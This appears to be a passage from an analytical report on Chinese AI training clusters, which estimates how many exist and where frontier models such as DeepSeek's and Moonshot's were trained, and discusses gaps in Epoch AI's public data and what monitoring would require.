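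Outsiders can't check this, because Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese clusters and the links to sources from the public data for *GPU Clusters*, to protect those sources. It also rounds the clusters' values to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000. Epoch AI may also cover Chinese models less well than others, although it thinks this matters little at the frontier.

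If the same 10% to 20% applied to training clusters, the five clusters with a named owner or a known size would imply a total of 25 to 50. This estimate is unreliable because journalists and researchers look hardest for the clusters behind famous models. But the official count of 52 large facilities also suggests that the table is incomplete. The table gives a size of about 10,000 chips or more for only three clusters, so most of China's large facilities are missing from it, though many of them may never have trained a leading model.

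The better-known developers also have more filled cells. DeepSeek and Moonshot account for half of the models but 11 of the 17 filled cells. ByteDance has two, both vague, though it may well have the largest fleet. This is partly because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed papers, and partly because American officials and journalists have investigated them. If someone investigated ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu as thoroughly, the number of known clusters would almost certainly rise. This bias makes frontier training look more concentrated than it is, so a claim that it depends on few clusters needs stronger evidence than a claim that it depends on many.

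A survey of the eight hubs would miss whatever part of Doubao's training took place in Southeast Asia, as well as the Hoppers that Alibaba reportedly provided for the Kimi models, if those chips are abroad. If the American official was right that V4-Pro's cluster is in Inner Mongolia, the survey should find it, as long as it covers private sites and looks beyond the approved zones. The training sites of the other eight models, including K3, are unknown. Most of those clusters are probably in the hubs, which hold over 80% of mainland capacity, but V3's could be in Hangzhou, outside the approved zones, and any of the others could be in a non-hub city such as Harbin or Datong. Anyone monitoring frontier training would therefore need to track Alibaba's and ByteDance's leases and purchases, at home and abroad, as well as survey the hubs.
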